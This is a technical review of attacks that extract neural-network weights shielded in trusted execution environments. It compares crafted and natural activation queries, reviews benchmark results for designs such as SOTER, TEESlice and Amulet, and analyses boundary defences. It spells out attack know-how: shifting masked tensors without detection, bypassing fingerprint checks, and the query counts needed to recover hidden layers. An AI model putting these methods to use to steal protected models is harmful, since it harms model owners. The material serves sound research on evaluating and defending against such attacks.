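Both methods end with an input to the whole model, so they produce reachable activations. In *Layer-Wise Data-Free CNN Compression* (2020), Horton, Jin and colleagues generated activations directly, without images. A batch-normalisation layer's output has a known mean and standard deviation in each channel, because both are parameters of the layer. They drew Gaussian tensors with those values, fed them to one convolution at a time, and trained a compressed copy of the convolution to give the same output. This is regression on pairs (h, g(h)), where the segment g is a single layer.

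At 50 percent accuracy on ImageNet, the method could remove 60 percent of the weights of MobileNetV1, a small image classifier, compared with 40 percent for deleting the smallest weights. When Horton and colleagues gave every channel mean 0 and variance 1 instead of its own mean and variance, performance fell.

That drop occurs because a pruned copy can't match the original everywhere, so the training tensors determine where it errs. Without pruning, any set of tensors that spans the space would identify a linear layer. Suppose a layer computes 3h₁ + h₂ and the copy can keep only one of the two weights. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and natural variances of 1 and 100, removing h₁ gives a mean squared error of 9 and removing h₂ gives 100. On training tensors with variance 1 in both entries, removing h₁ still gives 9 but removing h₂ gives only 1. Pruning therefore removes h₂, and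 the copy's mean squared error in normal use is 100.

This effect should be weaker when the owner knows the segment's architecture and can give the surrogate enough capacity to match it. The effect could still occur in a deep ReLU segment, where training may stop at an imperfect solution even though a perfect one exists.

Horton and colleagues also found that applying the ReLU to their random tensors made little difference to pruning. Without the ReLU, many entries were negative, and a layer that follows a ReLU never receives negative inputs in use. This suggests that impossible activations can be harmless for training a linear layer, but it is little evidence about hidden thresholds.

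The same tensors were useful for calibration, which sets the range of values that a low-precision model can represent. With these tensors and 8-bit numbers, MobileNetV2 scored 70.5 percent on ImageNet, compared with 62.0 percent when using a method that adjusted noise images to match the stored statistics. This result favours written activations over reachable ones, but the two methods also prepared the weights differently.

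These results do not show that training on random tensors needs few queries. Pruning converged after a few hundred steps of up to 128 tensors each, and 300 steps of 128 would use 38,400 tensors per layer. By contrast, solving for a convolution's weights can take fewer than 40 queries. Horton and colleagues had no reason to limit their queries, because they could run the original layer as often as they liked. Their copy also started from the original's weights, which an enclave owner doesn't have.

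Batch normalisation layers in the surrogate keep running averages of the activations they receive. *The Knowledge Within* (2019) warns that training on random data replaces these averages with ones that fail on real data, and recommends freezing the original averages. The enclave hides the originals, but the owner can recompute the surrogate's averages after training by running natural activations through it, without querying the enclave.

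### Activations on which two surrogates disagree

Active learning chooses the examples about which the learner is least certain, so unlike the sources so far, it uses what the surrogate has already learned. According to *ALDEN* (2026), *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) showed that this kind of selection can dramatically reduce the number of queries needed to copy decision trees and halfspaces (yes-or-no classifiers with a flat boundary).

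The gain from choosing queries carefully may be much smaller at an enclave boundary, because much of it comes from how little information a label carries, and the owner here sees a whole tensor. An attacker who sees only yes or no needs roughly 1,000 random queries to locate a threshold t on a line of length 1 to within 0.001, but only ten if each query halves the remaining interval. If the attacker instead sees the number a·ReLU(h − t), any two different queries on the active side are enough to calculate both a and t.

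It is also unclear how much active selection has achieved on large models. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) notes that complex models have reportedly been copied with one or two thousand queries, while research on active learning finds smaller savings in similar settings. It argues that the copying attacks succeed mostly because of the data the attacker already had. The zero-query result on VGG-11 supports this view. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) still says that basing each query on earlier answers reduces the total, but adds that current theory can't quantify the limits of extraction.

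An owner can measure uncertainty by training two surrogates from different random starts and finding activations on which their outputs differ. The surrogates agree in regions that both have learned well, so the method avoids querying those regions again. The search needs no queries to the enclave, since the owner runs both surrogates. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) cites DisGUIDE, an attack on whole models that uses disagreement to guide the generation of queries.

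Training many surrogates would take a lot of compute. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) instead creates variants of one stolen model by randomly switching off between 1 and 10 percent of its units, 5,000 times at each of ten rates. The paper uses these variants to study how much equally good copies differ. An owner might use such variants to rank candidate queries, although disagreement among slightly damaged copies is not the same as uncertainty about the hidden segment.

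Other attacks look for inputs on which the target and the copy disagree. *Data-Free Learning of Student Networks* (2019) used a generator network to train compressed models, and the attacks MAZE and DFME adapted the idea to model stealing. MAZE estimates how to improve its generator by querying the target with slightly changed inputs, and these extra queries don't directly train the copy. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that both attacks need millions of queries, while Knockoff Nets needs thousands. That ratio shouldn't carry over directly to an enclave owner, who can compute natural activations with the prefix and doesn't need a generator to imitate them.

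An unrestricted search for disagreement between surrogates will tend to leave the natural set, because nothing has forced them to agree elsewhere. In the earlier example, where one surrogate uses two neurons and the other uses one, the two differ only on negative entries, so the search would select tensors with negative entries. Those queries would reduce the worst-case error over all tensors but would not improve normal use after a ReLU. For on-distribution fidelity, the owner should search only among natural activations.

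Disagreement between the surrogates also does not always reveal the worst case. If both have missed a neuron that is active only in a small region, both will predict the same wrong output there, and the search will pass over that region.

### A fair test of the query source

None of these experiments changes only the query source while copying a middle segment, but work on related problems shows how to design one that does. *Beyond Statistical Priors* (2026) keeps the generator fixed and matches one block of layers at a time to find out which layers' statistics matter for generating training images. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares six attacks on a language model using the same target, initial surrogate and number of queries. The ranking of the attacks changed with the measure of success. The attackers saw only text, so the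 results provide no evidence about activations, but the design is easy to adapt.

The test would use one trained network, one shielded segment, and surrogates with the same architecture, starting weights, training loss and number of steps. Only the activations in the queries would differ between surrogates. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tried budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries, which would suit this test. Queries used to tune the learning rate or decide when to stop should count towards the budget, since some activation sources may need more tuning than others. The crafted tensors should have the same average energy as the natural ones, or the comparison would partly measure the effect of larger inputs.

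The test must also separate the effect of crafting activations from the effect of selecting them carefully. Comparing random photographs with crafted tensors chosen for disagreement would mix the two. The test therefore needs four groups: natural activations chosen at random or for disagreement, and crafted activations chosen in the same two ways. Mixtures, perturbations and unrelated images can be further groups.

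On-distribution fidelity would be measured by the error on activations from new photographs and the agreement between final labels after the suffix. To measure behaviour outside the natural set, each surrogate should be tested on every kind of crafted tensor, because a surrogate trained on perturbations will probably do best on perturbations. The experimenter, who owns the model, can also use its true gradients to search a stated set for the activation with the largest error, though the largest error found is only a lower bound on the worst case.

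The experiment should vary the number of hidden layers, since Li, Rakin and colleagues found small differences at two layers and large ones at eight. Each condition needs several random starts, because surrogates trained on identical answers can still disagree on inputs unlike those they were trained on. A surrogate trained without enclave queries would show how well the exposed layers and labelled data work alone.

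The number of photographs available to the owner should vary separately from the number of queries. With 100 photographs and 10,000 queries, crafted activations might help only because the owner has run out of natural ones. If the advantage disappears when the owner has 50,000 photographs, crafting made up for missing data rather than making each query more informative.

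## What evaluations of partitioned models have measured

Four evaluations published between 2022 and 2025 tested whether hiding part of a model makes it as hard to copy as hiding all of it. Their attackers send ordinary inputs to the whole model and learn from its final output. The results therefore provide much evidence about what exposed weights reveal but very little about what an attacker could learn from crafted activations.

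### A benchmark of five designs

Zhang and colleagues presented the broadest of these comparisons at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They narrowed 15 published designs to the ten that fit their threat model, then tested one from each of the five types listed earlier.

Their attacker starts from a public model combined with the exposed private weights, then trains it on collected images and the victim's labels, using the published code for Knockoff Nets. The attacker makes fewer queries than 1 percent of the number of training examples. This means fewer than 500 queries each for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 50,000 training images each, and fewer than 200 for UTKFace, a set of face photographs with 19,800 training images. The fourth dataset, STL-10, has ten classes of objects and animals.

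The evaluation uses two baselines. In one, nothing is shielded and the attacker takes the whole model. In the other, the black-box setting, the enclave holds the whole model, so the attacker has none of the private weights but knows which public model the developer started from. Zhang and colleagues divide the accuracy of each copy by the accuracy of the copy made in the black-box setting, then average the ratios.

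The table gives these averages for the conference paper's 12 combinations of three models and four datasets, except in the last column, which covers the 20 combinations in the extended version by Li and colleagues. That version adds two deeper image classifiers, ResNet34 and VGG19.

| Design | What the enclave holds | 12 cases | 20 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 3.92 | 4.27 |
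| Serdab | The first four layers | 4.03 | 4.10 |
| Magnitude | The largest 1 percent of the weights | 3.91 | 3.85 |
| SOTER | 20 percent of the layers, chosen at random | 3.76 | 4.20 |
| ShadowNet | The ReLU layers, with the exposed convolutions disguised | 4.28 | 4.56 |
| No shielding | Nothing | 4.28 | 4.57 |
| Full shielding | The whole model | 1.00 | 1.00 |

None of the five designs comes close to full shielding. SOTER, the one that hides middle layers, ranked first in the conference paper but third once Li and colleagues added the two deeper models. The conference paper lists the unshielded average as 4.28 in its table but 4.24 and 4.26 in its text.

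### SOTER case by case

The individual results are easier to interpret than the ratios. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues' copy of the SOTER-protected model was 92.61 percent accurate, compared with 95.91 percent for the unshielded model and 19.88 percent for the black-box copy. All 12 cases are below, as percentages of test images the copy classified correctly.

| Model | Dataset | Full shielding | SOTER | No shielding |
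|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | CIFAR-10 | 24.4 | 76.9 | 83.7 |
| AlexNet | CIFAR-100 | 10.7 | 50.8 | 56.6 |
| AlexNet | STL-10 | 15.3 | 37.6 | 76.6 |
| AlexNet | UTKFace | 48.6 | 58.9 | 90.0 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 19.9 | 92.6 | 95.9 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-100 | 15.4 | 79.3 | 81.6 |
| ResNet18 | STL-10 | 21.7 | 80.8 | 87.5 |
| ResNet18 | UTKFace | 45.4 | 76.4 | 90.8 |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 14.6 | 81.5 | 93.0 |
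| VGG16 | CIFAR-100 | 10.9 | 66.1 | 72.8 |
| VGG16 | STL-10 | 19.0 | 89.5 | 90.0 |
| VGG16 | UTKFace | 45.5 | 87.3 | 91.5 |

The simple averages are 24 percent for full shielding, 73 percent for SOTER and 84 percent for no shielding. In nine of the 12 cases, the attacker closed at least 85 percent of the gap between full shielding and no shielding. The clear exceptions are AlexNet on STL-10 and on UTKFace, where the attacker closed less than half of the gap. SOTER randomly chooses which layers to hide, so some of this variation may come from that choice.

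The ratios depend heavily on the accuracy of the black-box copy. UTKFace has only four classes, and the black-box copies were already about 45 to 49 percent accurate, so even a perfect copy could not have a ratio much above 2. On CIFAR-10, VGG19's black-box copy was 10.9 percent accurate, barely better than guessing among ten classes, so the SOTER copy's 87.3 percent accuracy gives a ratio of 8.

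The black-box baseline also looks weak. In the split-learning experiments described earlier, 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images were enough to produce a copy with about 50 percent accuracy without using any private weights. Zhang and colleagues' attacker had at most half as many labels but started from a public model, and reached only 14.6 percent with VGG16. The two studies used different images and training methods, so their results aren't directly comparable. But a better-tuned black-box attack would probably lower all the ratios without making the SOTER copies any less accurate.

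### When the attack fails

A low score in this benchmark does not always mean that a design hides much. With 1 percent of the weights hidden, the attacker's copy of ResNet18 was 89.9 percent accurate on CIFAR-10, while the copy of ResNet34 was only 14.3 percent accurate. The attacker's training probably went wrong for ResNet34, since the other 99 percent of its weights are unlikely to reveal so much less than ResNet18's do.

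AlexNet on STL-10 may be a similar case. The attack's copy of the ShadowNet-protected model was only 36.0 percent accurate, even though Zhang and colleagues report recovering 95 percent of the weights that ShadowNet disguises. SOTER's good result for the same model and dataset may therefore be due as much to the weakness of the attack as to the hidden layers.

Small differences in score also mean little. In four of the eight cases that Li and colleagues added, the copy of the SOTER-protected model scored higher than the original, by up to two points. All these results are best read as lower bounds on what an attacker can achieve, because a better training method could get more out of the same weights and labels.

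### Exposed weights explain most of the success

Zhang and colleagues attribute the attack's success to the order of steps in building these systems. A developer trains all of a public model on private data and then decides which layers to hide, so the training has also changed the layers left exposed.

The paper also proposes TEESlice, which reverses the order. The developer leaves the public model unchanged outside the enclave and trains small extra pieces, called slices, that run inside it, so the exposed weights contain nothing private. The same attack scored 1.23 on average against TEESlice, and the copy it produced of the ResNet18 model for CIFAR-10 was 31.4 percent accurate, compared with 92.6 percent under SOTER.

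This is good evidence that the exposed weights account for most of the attack's success, since the attacker sends the same kind of query and reads the same kind of label in both cases. TEESlice also masks the tensors that cross the boundary, but the masks can't explain the drop, because this attacker never uses those tensors. In another comparison with up to 30,000 queries, Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between TEESlice and full shielding.

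In *SOTER*, Shen, Qi and colleagues (2022) had reached a more favourable conclusion about their own design. They trained a substitute model on synthetic inputs and the victim's outputs, using 10 percent as many inputs as there were training samples. They reported that SOTER leaked about as little as eNNclave, which replaces the exposed private weights with public ones.

Their attacker had a relatively larger budget than Zhang and colleagues' but a much worse starting point. To copy VGG19, the attacker trained the smaller VGG13, initializing every unknown weight to a small random number. The test apparently treated SOTER's scaled weights as unknown, although scaling preserves the ratios between weights within a layer. For example, weights of 0.2 and −0.4 might become 0.6 and −1.2. Zhang and colleagues' attacker kept the exposed layers and used public weights for the rest.

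The two studies used different datasets and training methods, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the starting weights. Shen and colleagues made a more direct comparison within their own experiment by running the same attack on AegisDNN, which leaves its exposed weights unscaled. The copies became much more accurate as the exposed share grew.

The queries' contribution is less clear, because Zhang and colleagues' results table has no entry for a copy made with the exposed and public weights but no queries. The labels from the queries would add a few points if such a copy were already 85 percent accurate, but they would be essential if it were only 20 percent accurate.

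### How much the enclave would have to hold

To counter the attack, Zhang and colleagues tried hiding more layers in every design except ShadowNet, which has no setting for this. For SOTER, they hid 0, 10, 20, 30, 50, 70, 90 and 100 percent of the layers. They then looked for the smallest share of the model's computation that the enclave had to perform to bring the attack close to the black-box level.

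SOTER needed 100 percent in 10 of the 12 cases. The exceptions were the two AlexNet cases in which it had already done well, where it needed 84 percent for STL-10 and 61 percent for UTKFace. Over all 12 cases, SOTER averaged 95 percent, as did hiding the first layers. Hiding the largest weights averaged 91 percent, hiding the last layers averaged 82 percent, and TEESlice averaged 5 percent.

Because the steps were coarse, a result of 100 percent means that hiding 90 percent of the layers was not enough. A designer who wants to hide a few middle layers would be hiding far less than that. In these experiments, a short shielded segment offered little protection against an attacker who wants a working copy, even one who never interacts with the boundary.

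### Which layers SOTER hides

SOTER is the closest design in the benchmark to a shielded middle segment, but its hidden parts are usually very short. Shen and colleagues divide a network into operators, such as a convolution, a ReLU or a pooling step. Each operator that commutes with multiplication by a positive number has an 80 percent chance of going to the GPU. All others stay in the enclave, as do the first two operators.

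If each operator stays in the enclave with probability 0.2, independently of its neighbours, four out of five hidden runs contain a single operator. Shen and colleagues count 41 operators in VGG19 that could move. Of these, 18 are linear, and more than half are ReLU or pooling steps, which have no weights to hide. The enclave would keep about ten of the 41 on average, including the first two.

A typical run of hidden layers with weights is therefore a single convolution or dense layer. If the owner could write its input and read its output directly, the query counts for linear segments would apply, rather than the much larger counts for hidden ReLU layers. SOTER does not allow such direct access, because it also scales the tensors that cross the enclave boundary and checks the GPU's computations.

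The first two operators receive the model's input, so an owner who supplies an arbitrary image also supplies an arbitrary tensor at the enclave's input. The same is true of Serdab, which hides the first four layers. In both cases, reachable and crafted queries are the same, apart from any limit on pixel values.

### Choosing what to hide by simulating an attack

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *TensorShield*, try to find the parts of a model that matter most to an attacker. They work with individual weight tensors rather than whole layers, and give tensor k the score

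(average over its weights of ∂L/∂w · Δw) × (1 − cosine similarity of the two attention maps).

Here L is the training loss and Δw is a weight's most recent change in training. The first factor measures how much changing the tensor affected the loss. The second compares which parts of an image the private and public models respond to. A tensor gets a low score if both models respond to the same parts, since an attacker could then use the public version.

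Sun and colleagues then test the choice by simulating an attack. The attacker starts from the same mix of public and exposed weights as in the benchmark, then trains for about 100 passes over validation images that the victim has labelled, a set smaller than 1 percent of the training data. They aim to shield enough tensors to bring the copy's accuracy within, for example, one point of its accuracy under full shielding.

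In reported tests on four models and four datasets, TensorShield gave almost the same protection as full shielding. It reduced the accuracy of stolen copies by 28.5 percent on average, and by up to 46 percent, compared with earlier designs that shield some layers. It also ran 5.9 times as fast on average as designs that shield every layer.

This result is much better than SOTER's in the benchmark, probably in good part because of the choice of tensors. But the procedure adds protection until one particular attack stops working, so a good score against a similar attack is partly a result of the procedure itself. The simulation also leaves out the information an attacker could get from the boundary tensors. This matters for TensorShield because it masks only the tensors that could reveal whether an image was in the training data, so others can cross the boundary unmasked.

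### What the attackers could choose and see

The table compares the stealing attacks in the four evaluations.

| Evaluation | Inputs the attacker sends | Output used | Query budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Synthetic inputs to the whole model | The model's output | 10% of the number of training samples | SOTER leaked about as little as eNNclave |
| Zhang and colleagues | Collected images | Labels | Under 1% of the training data | SOTER copies 3.76 times as accurate as black-box copies |
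| Li and colleagues | Collected images | Labels | Under 1% of the training data | The same ratio is 4.20, over more models |
| Sun and colleagues | Validation images | Labels | At most 1% of the training data | Close to full shielding |

In every row, the attacker chooses an input to the whole model, and the model's own layers produce the activations that reach the later parts of the enclave. These activations are therefore all reachable, and most are probably natural or close to it. Shen and colleagues' synthetic inputs come closest to deliberately chosen queries, but they are still inputs to the whole model.

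None of the four papers compares crafted and natural activations using the same number of queries. Li and colleagues survey an input-altering attack but use the label-only attack in their experiments. Sun and colleagues assume that the system detects altered parameters and results, an assumption that makes crafted queries harder to use.

The measures of success would also miss much of what crafted activations might add. Zhang and colleagues mainly report accuracy on test images and also measure how often the copy's labels match the original's. Both measures use natural inputs, so neither tests the hidden layers on activations that such inputs don't produce.

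Zhang and colleagues' third measure uses inputs slightly outside the natural data. They alter test images by at most 0.03 per pixel value until the copy mislabels them, then count how often the original also mislabels them. A high rate suggests that the two models respond similarly to small changes around natural images. They report that this measure leads to the same conclusions as accuracy. However, it covers only inputs close to the natural data, and doesn't measure functional equivalence over a larger set or parameter recovery.

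### A stronger baseline from ordinary queries

In most of the benchmark's cases, crafted activations could give little further help to an attacker who wants a working copy of the model. On ResNet18 and CIFAR-10, the attacker came within 3.3 points of the original using fewer than 500 labels. Even perfectly chosen activations could only close that 3.3-point gap or reduce the already small number of queries.

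An owner who can read the boundary would also do better than this attacker, even without crafting anything, because the same photographs would give the owner full input and output tensors as well as labels.

For a single hidden convolution with a plain boundary, that can be enough to solve for the weights. If CIFAR-10 images enter VGG16 at their own size of 32 × 32, the minimum number of queries grows with depth as the map shrinks:

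| Hidden 3 × 3 convolution in VGG16 | Unknowns per filter | Equations per query | Fewest queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second block, 128 channels, 16 × 16 map | 1,153 | 256 | 5 |
| Third block, 256 channels, 8 × 8 map | 2,305 | 64 | 37 |
| Fourth block, 512 channels, 4 × 4 map | 4,609 | 16 | 289 |
| Fifth block, 512 channels, 2 × 2 map | 4,609 | 4 | 1,153 |

A budget just below 500 exceeds the minimum in all but the last row, whether the activations are natural or crafted.

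The published numbers for the label-only attack are the wrong baseline for judging crafted activations. If an attacker copied a hidden layer with 300 crafted queries while reading full output tensors, most of the improvement over the label-only attack might come from reading the tensors rather than from crafting the queries.

The fair test described earlier would be most informative where the existing attack produces a copy much less accurate than the original. AlexNet on STL-10 is one candidate, because the copy of the SOTER-protected model was 37.6 percent accurate and the original 76.6 percent. If natural boundary tensors alone closed that gap, the labels had limited the existing attack. If only crafted tensors closed it, that would be the first sign in these models that crafting itself reduces the number of queries needed to make a working copy.

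## What protections at the boundary do to crafted queries

The owner learns something from a crafted query only if the enclave processes the tensor and the owner can read a response that depends on it. A designer can therefore restrict which tensors the enclave processes or hide its responses from the owner.

### Range and sign checks

The protection that requires the least computation is for the enclave to inspect each tensor before using it. If the prefix ends in a ReLU, the enclave can reject any tensor with a negative entry. It can also reject tensors with entries larger than any that real inputs produce. Each test takes one comparison per entry, whereas a dense layer with 512 outputs needs 512 multiplications per entry.

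A sign check blocks the same probes as a ReLU at the start of the segment. The owner cannot find thresholds outside the nonnegative orthant or use negative entries to set a hidden layer's outputs. In a transformer's residual stream, where entries can be positive or negative, only the size limit applies. It blocks the very large probes that would let the owner control the input to the segment's second computation.

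Neither check protects a linear layer. An all-zero query and small impulses pass both, so the owner still needs only d + 1 queries to recover a dense layer, or four for the 64-channel convolution.

The enclave could also check for tensors with unusual statistics. An impulse has one nonzero entry out of 512, while a natural activation might have 250. But the owner can evade this check by adding a small step t to one entry of a natural activation h. The output changes by t times that entry's column of weights, so d + 1 queries are still enough to copy the weights. The copy is less accurate, though, because dividing by a small step magnifies the rounding error.

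### Verifying the layers before the enclave

A stronger protection requires the owner to prove that h came from the prefix. To verify this, the enclave needs the model's input x and evidence that every layer between x and h gave the right result. In TEESlice, Li and colleagues use Freivalds' check for linear layers.

Suppose the GPU claims that a layer's output is y = Wh. The enclave keeps a secret random vector s and computes v = Wᵀs once, in advance. It then accepts y only if

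s·y = v·h.

A correct y always passes. If the owner returns y + e, the two sides differ by s·e. In arithmetic modulo a prime p, a uniformly random s makes s·e zero with probability 1/p, or about one in two billion for a prime near 2³¹. With 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the check takes 1,024 multiplications instead of the 262,144 needed to repeat the layer. The check depends on keeping s secret, because an owner who knew s could choose an e that passes.

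Freivalds' check covers only linear layers, so the enclave has to compute the ReLUs itself. Li and colleagues attribute about 1.5 percent of a network's computation to non-linear layers. Moving data usually adds more overhead than this computation, since tensors must cross the boundary around every ReLU.

The enclave could instead recompute the whole prefix for a random sample of queries. Li and colleagues estimate that an enclave computes about 30 times more slowly than a GPU, so recomputing one query in 100 would add about 30 percent to the prefix's average running time. An owner who needs four crafted queries would escape detection 96 percent of the time, while one who needs 513 would escape 0.6 percent of the time. Li and colleagues describe their own check as periodic, so a few crafted queries could escape it too, but Freivalds' check needs little enough computation to run on every query.

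In SOTER, a system by Shen and colleagues, the enclave checks the GPU's work using inputs with known outputs. For each operation it hands to the GPU, the enclave records the correct outputs for ten random inputs. During use, it mixes those inputs in random proportions to make a new test input, called a fingerprint. Because the operation is linear, mixing the recorded outputs in the same proportions gives the expected output. The enclave sends a fingerprint along with each real tensor and compares the GPU's output for the fingerprint with the expected one.

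Shen and colleagues made 10,000 random changes to the weights on the GPU. The enclave detected all of them, 99.9 percent with fewer than ten fingerprints, and raised no false alarms. The checks took about a tenth of the running time, for example 4.6 of 45 milliseconds for VGG19.

Changing the weights affects both fingerprints and real data, but an owner who crafts a query needs to alter only the real tensor. If the owner must guess which of two tensors is real, each attempt has a 50% chance of detection. Four attempts would all go undetected one time in 16, and 513 attempts would practically never all go undetected.

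The enclave must also act on what it detects. Shen and colleagues suggest aborting the inference and preparing new secret scaling factors. The owner would lose that answer but could try again, so the enclave would have to refuse further queries to stop a patient attacker.

Even with perfect verification, the owner can choose the model's input and so can still send the enclave any activation that the prefix can produce. Verification therefore restricts the owner most when the network is cut early, because the prefix can then reach the smallest part of the activation space.

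### Why a mask needs an integrity check

Many designs send the GPU tensors that the owner should not read. The enclave adds secret noise r to the activation h, the GPU multiplies the sum by W, and the enclave subtracts Wr:

W(h + r) − Wr = Wh.

If the owner adds an error e to the GPU's result, the subtraction leaves it in place:

W(h + r) + e − Wr = Wh + e.

For example, let W = 2, h = 3 and r = 10. The GPU receives 13 and should return 26, from which the enclave subtracts 20 to get 6. If the owner returns 31 instead, the enclave gets 11, so the owner has added exactly 5 without knowing h or r. If the owner adds an error e before the multiplication, the enclave gets W(h + e).

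A mask therefore hides a tensor's value but does not authenticate it. An owner who can compute Wh, as in the first layer of a public model, can choose e to give the enclave any tensor they want. Deeper in the network, where Wh may depend on private weights, the owner can still shift the activation by a chosen amount. Li and colleagues pair the mask with Freivalds' check, which rejects a result containing such an error whenever the enclave runs the check.

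### Hiding the segment's response

Masking the segment's output removes most of what a crafted query could reveal. If the enclave returns g(h) + r, where r is fresh noise and the arithmetic is suitably modular, every returned value is equally likely, whatever g(h) is. The owner then learns only from the model's final output, which may be a single label.

The owner can still change an activation and see whether the label changes. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites several attacks that recover parameters from labels alone. Those attacks start from the model's input, so an owner who can also write activations might have an easier task.

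The suffix has to process the masked output, which again means returning to the enclave for each non-linear layer. Transformers have an additional problem because attention multiplies one activation by another. With a mask on each, the GPU computes

(q + r)(k + t) = qk + qt + rk + rt.

The enclave can compute rt in advance, but qt and rk depend on the input. Li and colleagues note that removing these two terms takes as much computation as the multiplication the enclave was meant to avoid. They replace some attention modules with a version that multiplies activations only by fixed weights. Replacing every module would considerably harm the model's performance, so training determines how many to replace.

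A designer could also extend the enclave to the end of the network and return only a label. This avoids masking the suffix, but the enclave has to compute more layers, and the owner can still craft the enclave's input.

### Separating private weights from the public backbone

TEESlice also confines private training to the slices inside the enclave and keeps it out of the exposed backbone. The developer starts with many slices that connect nearby backbone layers, each about 18 times smaller than the layer it feeds. Training gives every slice an importance score. The developer then repeatedly removes the least important slices and retrains the rest, as long as accuracy stays within 1 percent of the original model's.

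The enclave performed an average of 3.44 percent of the computation across 20 combinations of model and dataset. The protected models were on average 0.34 percent less accurate than the originals, excluding AlexNet, whose replacement used a larger backbone.

Small slices take little compute to run, but they would also be easy to copy at an unprotected boundary. For language models, Li and colleagues use LoRA slices, pairs of narrow matrices whose product adds a correction to a public layer's output. A slice with 4,096 inputs and an inner width of 8 has 65,536 weights, while a full square matrix has 16.8 million. Copying either one exactly takes 4,096 independent activations. The slice needs as many as the full matrix, despite having fewer weights, because each of its responses contains only eight independent numbers. One long prompt could supply all 4,096 activations.

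TEESlice therefore depends on its masks and checks to stop crafted queries, and the label-only attacks described earlier did not test that protection.

### Fresh masks throughout the network

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, avoid repeated trips to the enclave by putting a disguised copy of the whole model on the GPU. The enclave multiplies each weight matrix W by secret random matrices and gives the GPU Q₁⁻¹WQ₂. When the GPU receives a masked activation PXQ₁, it computes

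(PXQ₁)(Q₁⁻¹WQ₂) = P(XW)Q₂,

which is a masked version of the correct result. A ReLU would not survive this kind of mask, so the GPU first converts it into a random shuffle, applies the ReLU and converts it back. The enclave handles only the model's input and final output. For each inference, it subtracts new random numbers from the input and chooses a new P.

The owner can still overwrite tensors on the GPU but can't choose most of the effects. Adding E to a masked activation PXQ₁ adds P⁻¹EQ₁⁻¹ to the real one, and the owner knows neither P nor Q₁. Adding the same E in another inference causes a different change because P is new. The owner can still make two kinds of crafted query, replacing an activation with zeros or multiplying it by a known number, because the masks preserve both operations. These queries reveal little because the enclave returns only a label. Mao and colleagues' complete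 list of inference steps includes no check on the GPU's results, so the protection depends on the secret masks.

Amulet takes 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as unprotected GPU inference but is eight to nine times faster than running everything in the enclave. The disguised model needs more storage (266 MB instead of 90 MB for ResNet-50). The device can prepare new masks while idle, which takes about 0.7 seconds per inference for GPT-2 small.

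Mao and colleagues give a proof that the GPU's data reveal no information about the weights. This can't hold for every possible weight matrix, because multiplying by invertible matrices preserves rank, the number of independent rows. For full-rank matrices, the preserved rank reveals only that they have full rank. The guarantee excludes attacks through the model's ordinary inputs and labels.

### Broken shortcuts in masking

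The enclave must know Wr to remove a fresh mask r, and calculating Wr takes as much work as calculating Wh. Using the GPU therefore saves the enclave no work unless it prepares its masks in advance. Storing r and Wr as 32-bit numbers takes about 2.4 MB per token for one masked matrix in each of LLaMA-3 8B's 32 layers. A thousand tokens would need about 2.4 GB of masks, and the enclave can use each mask only once.

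Some designs save this work by storing a few noise vectors and mixing them in new random proportions each time. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) measured the benefit on LLaMA-3 8B. For a 128-token prompt, the first token took 3.61 seconds with stored noise and 187 seconds with fresh noise. Fresh noise was generally 37 to 55 times slower.

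The shortcut is insecure because the enclave always combines the same ten vectors, and an attacker can exploit this regularity. Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one LLaMA-3 8B layer in about six minutes by attacking a version of TransLinkGuard that used stored noise. They also bypassed the fingerprint checks in SOTER and in TSQP, a related system, because those fingerprints are mixtures of a few stored inputs too.

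The attacks ran on simulations of the protocols, and the integrity test assumed normally distributed activations. A real system might take more or less effort to break, but the noise would still have limited variety. The confidentiality attack uses activations the attacker chooses, so an enclave that verified the prefix would make that attack harder. An attacker who can recognise SOTER's fingerprints can answer them correctly and alter only real tensors, which restores the attacker's ability to craft queries.

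Designers face a similar trade-off when they disguise the exposed weights. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, point out that adding a full matrix of random numbers to W would hide it well. But the enclave would have to multiply the activation by that random matrix, which takes as much computation as the original layer. Practical designs therefore use simpler disguises, such as reordering or rescaling columns, or adding noise with a simple structure.

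ArrowCloak, one such design, failed against an attack that makes no queries, so restrictions on crafted queries would not have helped. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* reports recovering ArrowCloak's protected weights from the disguised weights and the public model that the developer started from. For three classifiers, the recovered models agreed with the originals on 94.4 to 99.5 percent of test inputs. More complex noise weakened the attack but required the enclave to store and compute more. In one language classifier, agreement fell from 95.5 to 48.1 percent as the number of noise directions rose from 64 to 512.

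Zhou and colleagues found a weakness shared by ArrowCloak, TSQP and another design, LoRO. They propose stronger disguises, which on average reduced the accuracy of stolen copies to the black-box level. They did not test these disguises against an attack adapted to the new design, and they do not claim general security. Their results also do not cover crafted queries, because the attacker they assume follows the protocol and never alters a tensor.

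### Coarser outputs

The enclave could round g(h) more heavily before returning it. If it returns numbers between 0 and 8 in 256 equal steps, rounding can change an output by up to about 0.016, or 32 times as much as 16-bit rounding does for numbers between 1 and 2. If the errors behave like random noise, an owner copying a linear layer would need about 1,000 times as many queries to average them down to the same level. This hinders the recovery of precise weights, and it affects the small steps used to find ReLU thresholds even more.

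Rounding the outputs does much less to prevent a working copy. The exposed suffix has to run on the rounded outputs, so the designer can't round so heavily that the model stops working. A surrogate whose errors are about as large as the rounding errors may therefore work nearly as well as the original. Rounding removes some of the accuracy advantage of crafted queries, but the owner can still train a surrogate on natural ones.

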